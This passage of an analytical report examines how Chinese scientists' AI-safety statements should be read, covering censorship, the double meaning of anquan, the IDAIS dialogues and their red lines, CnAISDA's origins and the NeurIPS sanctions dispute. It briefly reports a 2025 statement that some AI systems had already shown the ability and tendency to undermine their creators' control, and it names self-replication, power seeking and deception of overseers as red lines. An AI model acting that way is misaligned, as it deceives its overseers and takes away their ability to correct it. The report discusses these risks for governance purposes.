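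Many senior Chinese scientists share Zhu's doubts. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents these doubts as they appear in research papers, public statements and government plans. It also identifies practical reasons for China to pursue several approaches at once. An approach that needs few chips would suit China. So far, though, the evidence is against Zhu. Large models have kept improving in both countries since the interview, and no system trained on small data has caught up.

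If Zhu is right, export controls on chips will do little to keep China from building general AI, and the race narrative is about the wrong resource. His approach is also dangerous, because an agent that chooses its own tasks and acts on its own values is close to what many Western safety researchers fear most. Zhu presents a test he designed for such agents as part of the answer to this danger. It is modeled on developmental tests for infants and covers values as well as abilities.

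### Censorship, reprisals and travel limits

Logogram mentions no reprisals against Huang, Zhou or Zhang for what they said about superintelligence. Critics of the Chinese state's own use of AI have faced reprisals. Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had criticized facial recognition in the Beijing metro, later warned that big-data surveillance and a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. According to Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her.

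Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that China's debate about AI is quiet because the state controls it. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang warns against taking such support at face value. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. The limits therefore extend beyond criticism of the party to ordinary opinions about industry and culture.

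China also lacks independent organizations that could press such concerns. In the United States, digital rights groups, unions, environmental activists and parents all campaign on AI, and some go to court. Wang writes that since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, the Chinese government has crushed independent organizations of this kind, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labor activists. Chinese users can complain online about scams or lost jobs, but they have no independent group to campaign on their behalf.

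Company leaders are careful too. Wang's most recent example is Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that Meta tried to buy. The authorities barred its executives from leaving China while they investigated the purchase, which they eventually blocked. This is weak evidence about speech, because the executives got into trouble over a sale, not over anything they had said. Wang's older example is more relevant. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, dropped out of public view after criticizing financial regulators. Afra Wang's *Mandate of AI* (2026) offers a related explanation for Chinese engineers' modesty, that the state decides what AI is for and leaves companies to build it.

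Yaqiu Wang concedes that officials tolerate some criticism, especially when critics present it as a contribution to responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over the job, and the ruling attracted wide discussion. The government also restricts products it considers harmful, such as chatbots that create emotional dependence, but it decides for itself which concerns to act on.

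Self-censorship is harder to document, though Duff found probable examples in Chinese summaries of Western essays. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, admitted to it in a September 2026 blog post that went viral in China. Irene Zhang translated parts of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu predicted that AI would lead either to communism, the ruling party's official goal, or to a world in which a few technology companies control most resources. He wrote one sentence about the communist future and then stopped, explaining that he was worried about the censors.

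Travel limits affect who can speak to Western audiences in person. The Chinese government has for years restricted foreign travel by executives of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. In 2026 it extended the restrictions to top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, who now need approval to go abroad. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of the Bloomberg report, that the measures are not a complete ban and that it is unclear how many families they cover. The authorities plan to add more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. All of this rests on Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

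The government has made other restrictions public. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes border rules that took effect on September 15. They allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country for violating technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and AI services, said the rules are aimed at people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travelers. A researcher invited to explain a training method at a foreign conference may still wonder how much technical detail would count as an export.

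The declared aim of these measures is to protect technology, but they also mean that the company researchers Western audiences meet abroad will increasingly be those whom officials have allowed to travel. Audiences usually cannot tell whether an absent speaker was busy, failed to get a visa or was refused permission to leave.

### Interpreting public statements

Logogram acknowledges that speech in China is not free. Experts generally avoid stating views that conflict with party guidelines, and prominent people may sometimes repeat a message they have been told to give. But where the leadership has not yet settled on a policy, experts have considerable room to comment on their own subject, and what they choose to say gives some indication of what they think.

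Logogram answers the suspicion that the scientists want to deceive foreigners by arguing that few foreigners ever hear these speeches. The speeches have mainly influenced Chinese listeners, who regard these scientists as among the most authoritative voices on how AI may affect society.

This answers the charge of deception well but does little to answer Wang, because a scientist can be sincere about superintelligence and still say nothing about state surveillance. Some scientists may also be trying to impress their peers. Logogram thinks it plausible that some experts talk about safety largely to be seen as farsighted, especially if they took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say.

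Logogram's reasoning suggests considering a statement's audience, language and date, and the possible risk to the speaker. A speech in Chinese to a Chinese audience is unlikely to be diplomacy. A warning that could damage the speaker's career is more credible than one that could help it. The date matters because the official line changes. Xi's first known public mention of the risk of losing control of AI came in July 2026, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Huang and Zhang had raised the risk years earlier, so they were not simply repeating Xi, as a scientist who raises it today might be.

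Zhu Songchun criticized the state of Chinese AI in a speech at a technology forum in Beijing on March 29, 2025, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. He said that Chinese AI was exciting on the surface but "chaotic" in substance. He accused the media of exaggerating and said that officials, who understood little about AI, were under pressure to make policy based on a distorted picture. He called six celebrated start-ups overvalued and unprofitable, and said that China's own limited understanding was a greater obstacle than foreign restrictions.

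Zhu gave the speech in Chinese to a Chinese audience, two months after DeepSeek's success, when state media were full of praise for Chinese AI and a speaker had good reason to join in. The speech seems to have caused him trouble. Some commercial outlets reported it, but the main state media left out his warnings. On April 15, a Peking University institute issued a "clarification" on Zhu's behalf, saying that some media had misrepresented remarks from a closed-door meeting. China Media Project suspects that the authorities were displeased, which is likely but not proven.

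All four considerations suggest that Zhu meant what he said, though he did have something to gain, because his institute favors a different method from the one the companies he criticized use. He also expressed doubts about copying American companies in the January interview, which suggests those doubts are genuine. The state broadcaster CGTN gave foreigners a milder version in an English-language interview in March 2026. In the remarks Geopolitechs published from that interview, Zhu criticized entrepreneurs who use the term AGI to raise money, but not Chinese officials or journalists.

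Favoring statements in Chinese can mislead, however, because an expert may find it safer to publish an awkward finding abroad. A column in the Taipei Times mentions medical researchers linked to Tsinghua who asked whether Chinese hospitals were adopting DeepSeek's models "too fast, too soon". They published in JAMA, an American medical journal that few ordinary Chinese readers will see.

### Control and speed

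Western readers may also misunderstand a sincere statement by assuming that Chinese and American experts are debating the same question. Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that they are not. Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and wrote the article just after Xi's visit to Washington in September. In Lee's view, the American debate is between safety and speed. It concerns how fast companies should develop frontier AI when they have limited ability to test and secure it, and whether a model could escape human oversight. Lee sees the main Chinese debate as one between control and speed. The party wants the whole economy to adopt AI quickly but worries that this will weaken its command over information, data and social order.

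Lee's clearest evidence is an essay published that month by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He recommended stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not suggest slowing AI development.

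Lee also finds this division in the bureaucracy. Chen's ministry and the CAC favor control. The National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry favor speed, since they carry out a plan for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Lee admits the two camps overlap. People who worry about frontier risks, like Zhou and his colleagues in Shanghai, form a smaller community with much less authority than either camp. Companies have their own reason to treat such risks as secondary, because a politically sensitive chatbot answer can put them out of business long before a dangerous capability does.

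Another explanation is that Chinese officials trust the state to stop a rogue AI. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. That would not work for open-weight models such as Kimi and Qwen, which run on computers all over the world.

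The difference may reflect China's technical position more than its political system. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and take it more seriously now that the models are close to the frontier. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) that Chinese companies expect to build on American solutions to the hard problems of alignment and security. If Lu is right, the Chinese debate should become more like the American one as the gap closes, whereas Lee's view implies that political control will remain the main concern however good the models become.

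Official language has moved somewhat in the direction Lu would predict. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. A Chinese scientist can now cite a party journal when warning about superintelligence. Supporting a pause, as Huang did in 2023, is probably harder, since in September the foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", according to Lee.

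### What anquan does to translated statements

Anquan can mean both "safety" and "security", which makes it easy to confuse the two debates. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed a pledge on AI anquan. The official English version translates this as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

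China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is skeptical, citing standards that the CAC released three months after the pledge, also in the name of AI anquan. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions, update the questions at least monthly, and guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including threats to national unity. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats promoting human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards, so China Media Project thinks they probably understood the pledge the same way, with political security first.

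That conclusion is too strong. Any company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must meet the CAC's standards, whatever it believes about other risks, and it can filter answers about Taiwan while testing seriously for dangerous capabilities. But Singer's reading is also uncertain, since a company can sign a promise of anquan without worrying about loss of control.

The political meaning affects foreign users too. China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's Qwen named some and added official talking points. This was only one question, but it illustrates a disagreement about safety. Some Western safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks, while Chinese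 regulators demand part of the same behavior in the name of safety.

Translation can also hide agreement. The English title of Huang's 2021 paper refers to "Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", but an English-speaking researcher would describe the three dangers named in the paper as safety problems.

The Chinese word for "controllable" (可控) causes similar trouble. Arcesati notes that in Chinese policy it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Readers can often infer the meaning from the dangers a speaker lists. The fake videos of leaders that Chen mentions concern the security of the government, while the accidents Zhang mentions concern safety in the Western sense. Short official statements are harder to interpret. During his visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must remain under "human control", but Lee points out that he did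 not specify which humans should have that control.

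## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and other joint documents

Several of the Chinese scientists who warn Chinese audiences about AI have also signed statements with Western colleagues. Many of these statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings that began in 2023. IDAIS is a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts from different countries discuss policy without negotiating for their governments. Its statements appear in both English and Chinese.

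### How the dialogues work

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang called the first meeting. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, have won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang was president of Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum, founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, supports the series. IDAIS says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

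Most participants are senior computer scientists. Others work on law and policy, and a few have held high office, such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs in China, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. They discuss risks and possible rules, then agree on a text. In London they drafted and signed it over three days, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a news item from Tsinghua IIIS, the institute that Yao heads. The organizers do not say who writes the first draft or what happens when someone objects. A signature therefore shows that a person could accept the whole text, but not that they proposed any of it.

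The scientists usually present the result to people with power. In Beijing they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, according to FAR AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Venice they met policymakers, and in Shanghai they again met Chinese officials and executives. The organizers report that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this may have been politeness.

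### The first four statements

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research center, CHAI, contains the group's statement and lists its 19 signatories. Four of them worked at institutions in mainland China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang. The group wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. It asked governments to require registration of powerful models, including open-source copies, and independent audits of their developers. It also said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The group wanted clear "red lines", with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but did not say what the lines should be.

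Five months later, in Beijing, a larger group proposed some. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- Replication or improvement: an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: a system should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
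- Weapons: a system should not make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: a system should not be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception: a system should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other lines.

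Most of these limits apply to what a system can do, so a regulator could in principle test for a violation before anyone is hurt. The limit on deception protects the others, because a model that hid its abilities would pass the tests. But words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" can be interpreted in many ways. The signatories accepted that researchers still had to make the limits testable, and wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. They also proposed that companies should have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their home country's rules met a common standard. The US and Chinese governments would both find that hard to accept, since foreigners would be judging their regulation.

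The group repeated the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety, which Zhang Hongjiang had now signed twice. Yet within weeks of the meeting, at the Beijing panel that ChinaTalk translated, he asked only whether developers should spend at least 10 or 15 percent. His signature was therefore a poor guide to the figure he would argue for in person. He may have chosen a lower number for a different audience, or he may never have thought a third realistic.

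The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines. That agreement is less surprising if the organizers mainly invited people who were already worried.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was mostly about institutions. Gardels reprints its recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Under a "safety assurance framework", governments would set early-warning thresholds some way below the red lines. A model under the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. The group also wanted an international body to coordinate national safety authorities, and funds for research on verification, so that countries could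 check each other's claims. Futurism complained that the statement was vague about the risks. That is partly unfair, because the statement refers back to the Beijing red lines, but it does cover remedies in much more detail than how a catastrophe would happen.

The wording of the Venice statement may also show Chinese influence. Its central phrase describes AI safety as a "global public good", meaning something that benefits every country regardless of who pays for it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that Xue Lan of Tsinghua was the lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions on the same idea. It was published in July 2024, two months before he signed the Venice statement. But Xue did not introduce the phrase, though he may have helped to make it central. It had already appeared in passing in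 the English text of the Oxford statement, which he did not sign.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with deception. The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. In Beijing, deception had still been something to prevent. They called for safety tests before and after release, red lines that countries could verify, and systems that are safe by design. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the meeting, holds a similar view that developers should build safety in from the start. But Russell's center at Berkeley has long worked toward "provably beneficial" systems, so the passage could as easily have come from there.

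Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that Yao also praised Shanghai's advantages as a center for AI safety governance. It presents the IDAIS statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control, although three earlier IDAIS statements had already raised the matter.

### The London declaration

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from April 17 to 19, 2026. The full declaration, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), is more about criminals and terrorists than about AI systems that act on their own. The signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and they thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Loss of control, the main worry in Shanghai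 nine months earlier, appears only briefly near the end.

For cyberattacks, the signatories want governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold would need testing before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. They want a "legal compact" to make these duties binding, because they do not think voluntary promises are enough. Trusted defenders would get the model early so that they could repair weaknesses before others exploited them. Developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous models, and the leading AI countries would share warning signs of attacks. For biology, the main proposals are mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and graded oversight of models, similar to laboratory safety levels.

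Open-weight models are the hardest case because a developer cannot check who uses them or withdraw them after release. The signatories say delay is particularly important before such releases. They also recommend filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, though they admit this will not be enough for long. These measures would affect Chinese companies more than American ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed anyway, which is some evidence that Chinese participants do not simply defend their country's industry. However, the declaration is not binding, so signing it required little sacrifice.

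The English and Chinese versions give different figures for what is at stake. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese figure is ten times lower for money and ten times higher for lives, which looks like a translator's mistake.

The difference in the footnote on "non-state actors" matters more. The English definition includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and ability to misuse AI. The Chinese definition covers those who act without a government's authorization. A private company that hacks on a government's behalf could therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not under the Chinese one. The United States and China have long accused each other of cyberattacks, so this is one of the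 first cases their negotiators would have to settle.

The two governments can discuss attacks by non-state actors more easily than attacks by states, because neither side has to discuss its own hackers. R. David Edelman takes up the same subject in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), drawing on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security to discuss shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks and the prospects for new government talks.

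The declaration also says that frontier systems can already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and can carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. In two years, AI had come close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks and may have crossed it. In Shanghai, the signatories had already described behavior close to the red line on deception. No government had set up the shutdown procedure that the Oxford group asked for.

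### The argument from shared risk

Supporters of these meetings argue that a danger to everyone needs discussion among everyone who could cause or prevent it. The scientists who met in Venice wrote that the risks were global and so required global governance. Yao was blunter at a 2024 conference in Shanghai, where he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that without action "we are going to be eliminated" (quoted by Singer and colleagues). American visitors have reached similar conclusions for more practical reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control, and concludes that engaging China on shared risks serves American interests.

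The argument is that a dangerous model built in one country can do harm in another, so no country can protect itself by regulating only its own companies. Each country also has a reason to relax its rules if it expects its rival to do so. Mutual restraint could solve this, but the two sides would first have to agree on which abilities are dangerous and how to detect them. Scientists can work on those questions before their governments are ready to negotiate.

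An American who thinks the United States is well ahead may reject the last two steps, believing that staying ahead is safest and that talks would only slow down the more careful side. That view was easier to hold when the gap between the two countries' models was years rather than months. The argument for talks also fails if one side would break any agreement, which is why the Venice group wanted money for verification.

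Another objection is that contact leaks useful knowledge. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers worry about accidentally improving technology with military uses, and that proposed laws would restrict joint AI research with China. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. The public statements reveal no technical secrets because they consist of policy recommendations. Outsiders cannot judge what people say in the private sessions, where the scientists in Beijing discussed their research plans.

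Even if the argument is right, it supports contact between experts more directly than it supports a larger place for Chinese researchers in public debate. A few dozen experts meeting privately can agree on red lines without American voters hearing about it. Publicity helps when the obstacle is political, such as when voters or legislators assume that nobody in China would take part.

### The comparison with Pugwash

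Supporters often compare IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. The Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, and Gardels, who edits its magazine, Noema, credits Pugwash with influencing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

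The historical record supports the more modest claim that Pugwash was one of several causes of arms control. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few on Soviet territory. The governments still could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed the next year left underground tests legal. On missile defense, American scientists argued for much of the 1960s that a shield would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders rejected this at first but agreed to strict limits in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts did affect Soviet policy. But the Cuban missile crisis also encouraged the test ban, and missile defenses were expensive and worked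 badly.

The comparison does answer one common objection to IDAIS, that its Chinese participants cannot speak freely. Soviet participants could not speak freely either, and their government decided who could travel. They were useful partly because that government trusted them and they could take arguments back to it. Xue Lan's position as a government adviser is likewise an advantage if the aim is to reach the Chinese leadership, but it is a reason for caution if the aim is to find out what Chinese researchers think.

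In other respects, AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons. Governments owned the weapons, so a scientist who persuaded a few leaders could change policy. Private companies build most frontier AI and have few representatives at these meetings. Seismographs could detect a large explosion from another country, but nobody has a comparable way to detect what a model in a foreign data center has learned. Pugwash also had more time. Six years passed between its first meeting and the test ban, and another nine before the treaty on missile defense. The London group said governments had about a year to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

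### From Bletchley Park to a Chinese safety institute

The best-documented effect of this kind of contact is inside China. Singer and colleagues, in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, trace the origin of CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents.

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Chinese regulators were more concerned with politically sensitive content at the time. In 2023 leading Chinese scientists signed international statements on extreme risks. Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, despite objections at home. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that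 the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the same event.

Singer and colleagues argue that this gave a small group of well-connected Chinese experts a model and a motive. At the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. In July, the party leadership set a goal of establishing a system to supervise AI anquan. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some websites were already presented as the institute's. In September, Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name of a planned Chinese network. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

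Foreign influence is clearest in the design of the new body. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, and a document from the launch mentions evaluation, research and standards, which are close to the British institute's original tasks. Its structure, a network of existing organizations, resembles those that Canada, France and India had chosen.

There is weaker evidence that contact changed the government's mind about the risks. China might have created such a body anyway, since ten jurisdictions had one by the time of the Paris summit and China would not have wanted to be left out. Singer and colleagues themselves think that official support came mainly from a wish to take part in international discussions. The party's 2024 decision also had domestic causes, and its official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy, not loss of control. No one can know what would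 have happened without Bletchley Park. The Carnegie Endowment also has some stake in the answer, because its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement.

CnAISDA's practical importance is also uncertain. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and it did not test models itself, though some of its members did. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues consider the pledge on AI anquan by 17 Chinese companies a more practical result. They treat it as a domestic version of the promises developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which Zhipu was the only Chinese company to have signed at the time.

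The Carnegie study does show that visibility abroad can strengthen scientists' standing at home. The experts who had joined foreign meetings became the natural choice to represent China when it wanted an institute. In Seoul, Concordia AI similarly cited the dialogues' Beijing meeting in its case for international red lines. In both cases, contact with Western experts gave the Chinese participants something they could use later, whether or not it taught the Western public anything.

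### Other statements and reports

Four other documents from these years carry the names of scientists from both sides. None offers good evidence of which ideas came from China.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, Yi Zeng, and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. They endorsed a text that was already written. The statement's brevity also helped to attract heads of American companies, among them Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who have not signed the much more demanding IDAIS statements of 2023 to 2025.

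The October 2025 statement on superintelligence goes further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, counted almost 65,000 signatures within weeks. It lists Yao among the scientists and, among the company executives, Peng Zhang, who appears to be the Zhipu chief executive who had signed the Beijing red lines. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Ya-Qin Zhang. These signatures could help persuade an American who believes that no one in China would consider stopping. They are a weaker guide to policy, since in 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed a proposal merely to slow down.

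The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang helped to plan the first edition, in 2025, and Zhang Hongjiang was one of its many authors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers how to assess risks, how to build trustworthy systems and how to control them. Its topics include loss of control and secure facilities for testing models. Rival governments can agree on such a list more easily than on a treaty, because they can support better tests without promising to act on the results.

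The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the most substantial of the four and gives the clearest account of who did what. Governments commissioned the series at Bletchley Park to summarize the evidence on general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 33 writers below Bengio, the chair. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, works for Concordia AI in Beijing. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were two of the 24 senior advisers, who reviewed the draft. Yi Zeng sat on the advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to include. Under the report's terms, panel members also promote the findings in their own countries, so Zeng's role may matter more in China than it did in shaping the text.

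The 18 companies that reviewed the draft include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and LG and Naver from South Korea. None is from mainland China, although the document discusses Chinese models at length. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, highlights the document's passages on DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, on China's governance framework and on the pledge by 17 companies. Ng might have supplied some of this material, but so might Scott Singer, another of the writers, who studies Chinese AI policy in Washington. Staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba could have corrected any errors about their own safety work, but nobody appears to have formally asked them.

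### The same few names

IDAIS's lists of signatories for its first four meetings include 25 people at mainland Chinese institutions, who signed 44 times in total. They made up 4 of the 19 signatories in Oxford, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 12 of 32 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Six of them account for 20 of the 44 signatures, five signed twice and 14 signed once.

| Scientist or official | Institution | IDAIS statements, 2023–2025 | Some other joint documents |
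|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua | 4 | Superintelligence statement; Safety Report 2026 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua | 4 | Extinction statement; superintelligence statement; Singapore Consensus 2025; Safety Report 2026 |
| Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 3 | Extinction statement; Safety Report 2026 |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua | 3 | Singapore Consensus 2025 |
| Fu Ying | Tsinghua | 3 | None of these |
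| Zhang Hongjiang | Beijing Academy of AI | 3 | Singapore Consensus 2025 |

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed in London, so they have signed all five IDAIS statements. The same people appear in documents outside the table. Yao and Xue co-wrote a paper on extreme risks with 23 others, which the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* announced before its publication in *Science*. Yi Zeng and Russell both signed a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former political leaders. Zeng and Xue also spoke on Capitol Hill in April 2026. A Western reader who sees five or six such documents may think that a growing number of Chinese scientists support them, when many of the signatures come from the same people.

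The group of regular Western signatories is small too. Bengio and Russell have also signed all five statements, and only one employee of a leading American developer, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, signed any of the first four. Chinese companies were slightly better represented, with signatories from Zhipu, ByteDance and the start-up StepFun. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had none, so the statements provide little evidence about whether the engineers who build the best-known Chinese models share these worries.

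Meeting every few months has some advantages, because people get to know one another and can disagree without ending the relationship. Fu Ying and Bengio both signed the Beijing and Venice statements. In February 2025 Fu argued in the South China Morning Post that open-source models are safer than closed ones in one respect, because more people can find their faults. She was answering Bengio, who has warned that releasing very capable models openly could be catastrophic. Western readers could learn more about the differences between the two sides from that exchange than from any of the joint statements, which had to omit points of disagreement.

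The United Nations scientific panel on AI balances its 40 members by region and sex, and this way of choosing people produces different names. According to Fudan University (2026), the panel's first report, in July 2026, had two authors from China. One was Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business, who had signed none of the IDAIS statements of 2023 to 2025.

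## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute of March 2026

Most researchers in China will never be invited to a dialogue like IDAIS. They meet foreign colleagues mainly at technical conferences, and NeurIPS is the most prominent of these in AI. In March 2026, its organizers published a rule that seemed to exclude some of China's best-known technology companies. The organizers corrected it four days later, but by then Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott.

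### Why a NeurIPS paper matters

AI researchers usually publish their best work at conferences, not in journals. Google's paper on the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, appeared at NeurIPS in 2017. Submissions to the conference rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to figures a forum user posted (root, in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*).

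Other researchers review the submissions without pay, and area chairs supervise the reviewers. The 2025 conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis for people who work in AI. An accepted paper helps its authors find jobs, and companies recruit at the conference.

In China, such papers also count in formal evaluations. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the professional association for computer scientists, sorts conferences into classes, and according to 雷峰网, universities use these classes to decide on promotions and assess performance. A rule about who may submit to NeurIPS can therefore affect a Chinese researcher's career even if nobody abroad reads the paper.

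### From the handbook to the apology

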